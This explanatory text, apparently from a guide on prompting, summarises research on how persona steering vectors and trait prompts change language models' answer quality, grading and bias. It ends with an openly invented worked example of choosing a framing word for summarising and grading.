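A trait's average effect can hide large differences between tasks. Wu and Henriksson steered three open models towards and away from seven traits while the models answered ten school assignments in science and English. They used steering vectors rather than words in the prompt, so a plain instruction may have effects of a different size.

In Qwen3-4B, the average change in answer quality was 0.26 on English questions and 0.07 on science questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Wu and Henriksson suggest that English questions leave more freedom to choose evidence and arguments. The steering often damaged the content as well as the tone, and the faults included invented evidence and contradictions.

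The paper's headline claim of effects up to 11 times larger on English questions comes from Qwen3-32B, where the average changes were 0.105 and 0.010. But no trait had a statistically significant overall effect in that model, and dividing by a number close to zero easily produces a large ratio. The almost fourfold difference in Qwen3-4B is more reliable.

Steering a model towards a desirable trait did not necessarily improve its work. Steering Qwen3-4B towards "humorous" lowered its average score by 0.42, but steering it towards the opposite of any of the seven traits also lowered quality, with "serious" and "factual" among the most damaging opposites. Wu and Henriksson used the same strength for every trait without adjusting for vector length, so they pushed the model harder towards some traits than others. A weaker push towards "factual" might have done less harm.

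They also had the steered models grade 4,500 answers. Steering towards "evil" or "impolite" generally made the grading harsher, and steering towards "good" or "optimistic" made it more lenient. The largest change was in gpt-oss-20b, where steering towards "good" raised the average mark by 0.23. In the two Qwen models, no trait moved the overall average by more than about 0.03.

The effect on one assignment was much larger than that small average. When Qwen3-4B graded an essay about censorship, its marks under the harshest and most lenient traits differed by 0.34, compared with only 0.02 for a science question about cell membranes. A developer who tested a grader only on science questions could therefore pick a trait that distorts essay marks.

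The comparison was with the same model's marks without steering, so it doesn't show whether a harsher grader is less accurate. The unsteered model may have been too generous. Wu and Henriksson recommend trying each trait on answers that people have already graded and rejecting traits that shift the average mark a lot. Comparing each mark with the human one would be better, because a grader can get the average right and still give individual students the wrong marks.

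Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, tested the Big Five traits on three very different benchmarks. MMLU tests knowledge, GAIA tests the multi-step tasks that an AI agent might do, and BBQ tests social bias. In one version, the prompt showed examples of all five traits and then told the model to adopt one. The changes from the model's ordinary results were:

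| Trait | Gemma 2 2B: MMLU / GAIA / BBQ | Llama 3 8B: MMLU / GAIA / BBQ |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −6 / +8 / −2.7 | −1 / −2 / +3.8 |
| Agreeableness | −7 / +9 / −0.3 | −1 / −4 / −2.4 |
| Neuroticism | −8 / +6 / +7.3 | 0 / −6 / −0.9 |
| Openness | −7 / +8 / +1.9 | −2 / 0 / +13.1 |
| Conscientiousness | −7 / +8 / −1.1 | −4 / 0 / +10.3 |

(MMLU and GAIA are in percentage points of accuracy. On BBQ, a positive change means more stereotyped answers and a negative one means more answers that go against the stereotype.)

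Every trait changed Gemma's performance by nearly the same amount, making it worse at knowledge tasks and better at agent tasks. Anxious and conscientious characters are unlikely to have such similar effects, so the shared part of the prompt, which includes examples of all five traits, probably caused most of the change. A control prompt with the same examples but no request to adopt a trait would test this.

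The bias results depended more on the trait and the model. Asking for conscientiousness hardly changed Gemma's score but made Llama's answers considerably more stereotyped. A developer who checked only knowledge and agent tasks would miss that effect.

The steering method also matters. When Handa and colleagues used a steering vector for agreeableness in Gemma, accuracy fell by 45 points on MMLU but by only 6 on GAIA. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25 percent. Unless Gemma started at 70 percent or higher, the steered model did worse than guessing, which suggests that many of its answers were unusable. Its apparent change in social bias, a shift of 29.7 away from stereotypes, is therefore weak evidence of how agreeableness affects bias.

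### An illustrative choice between three words

Suppose a developer wants one framing word for summarising incident reports and another for grading short answers. The candidates are "careful", "sceptical" and "concise", and the template is "Be ___." The results below are invented.

Managers will read the summaries on their phones, so the target behaviour is brevity. Before testing, the developer decides that a summary must keep at least 75 percent of the key facts on average, and that no more than 10 percent of summaries may contain an unsupported claim. The results on 200 reports are:

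| Word | Average length | Key facts kept | Summaries with an unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 words | 82% | 9% |
| Careful | 185 words | 86% | 6% |
| Sceptical | 160 words | 74% | 8% |
| Concise | 85 words | 79% | 7% |

"Concise" is the best choice, because it produces the shortest summaries and meets both limits. "Careful" keeps more facts and would suit an archive, where length matters less. With "sceptical", the model writes doubts about the reports instead of summarising them, and omits some facts to make room.

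For grading, the model marks each answer right or wrong. A teacher has already marked the 200 test answers, half of them right and half wrong:

| Word | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Agreement with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 10% | 83% |
| Careful | 84% | 10% | 87% |
| Sceptical | 93% | 31% | 81% |
| Concise | 72% | 10% | 81% |

With "careful" in the prompt, the model agrees with the teacher most often. With "sceptical", it catches the most wrong answers but rejects nearly a third of the right ones. "Sceptical" could still be the better choice if the teacher reviews every rejected answer, since the teacher can correct an unfair rejection but will never see a wrong answer that the model accepts.

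The developer then tests "careful" and the plain prompt on 200 new answers. The prompt with "careful" matches the teacher on 85 percent of them and the plain prompt on 83 percent, so the gain has shrunk from 4 points to 2. If the two versions differ on 10 percent of the answers, the standard error of that gain is 2.2 points, so the word may not help at all. The developer could test about 1,000 more answers or keep the plain prompt. "Concise" also needs a final test. A 55-word difference in average length over 200 reports is unlikely to be luck, so this test is mainly to check that the reports still keep enough of the facts.
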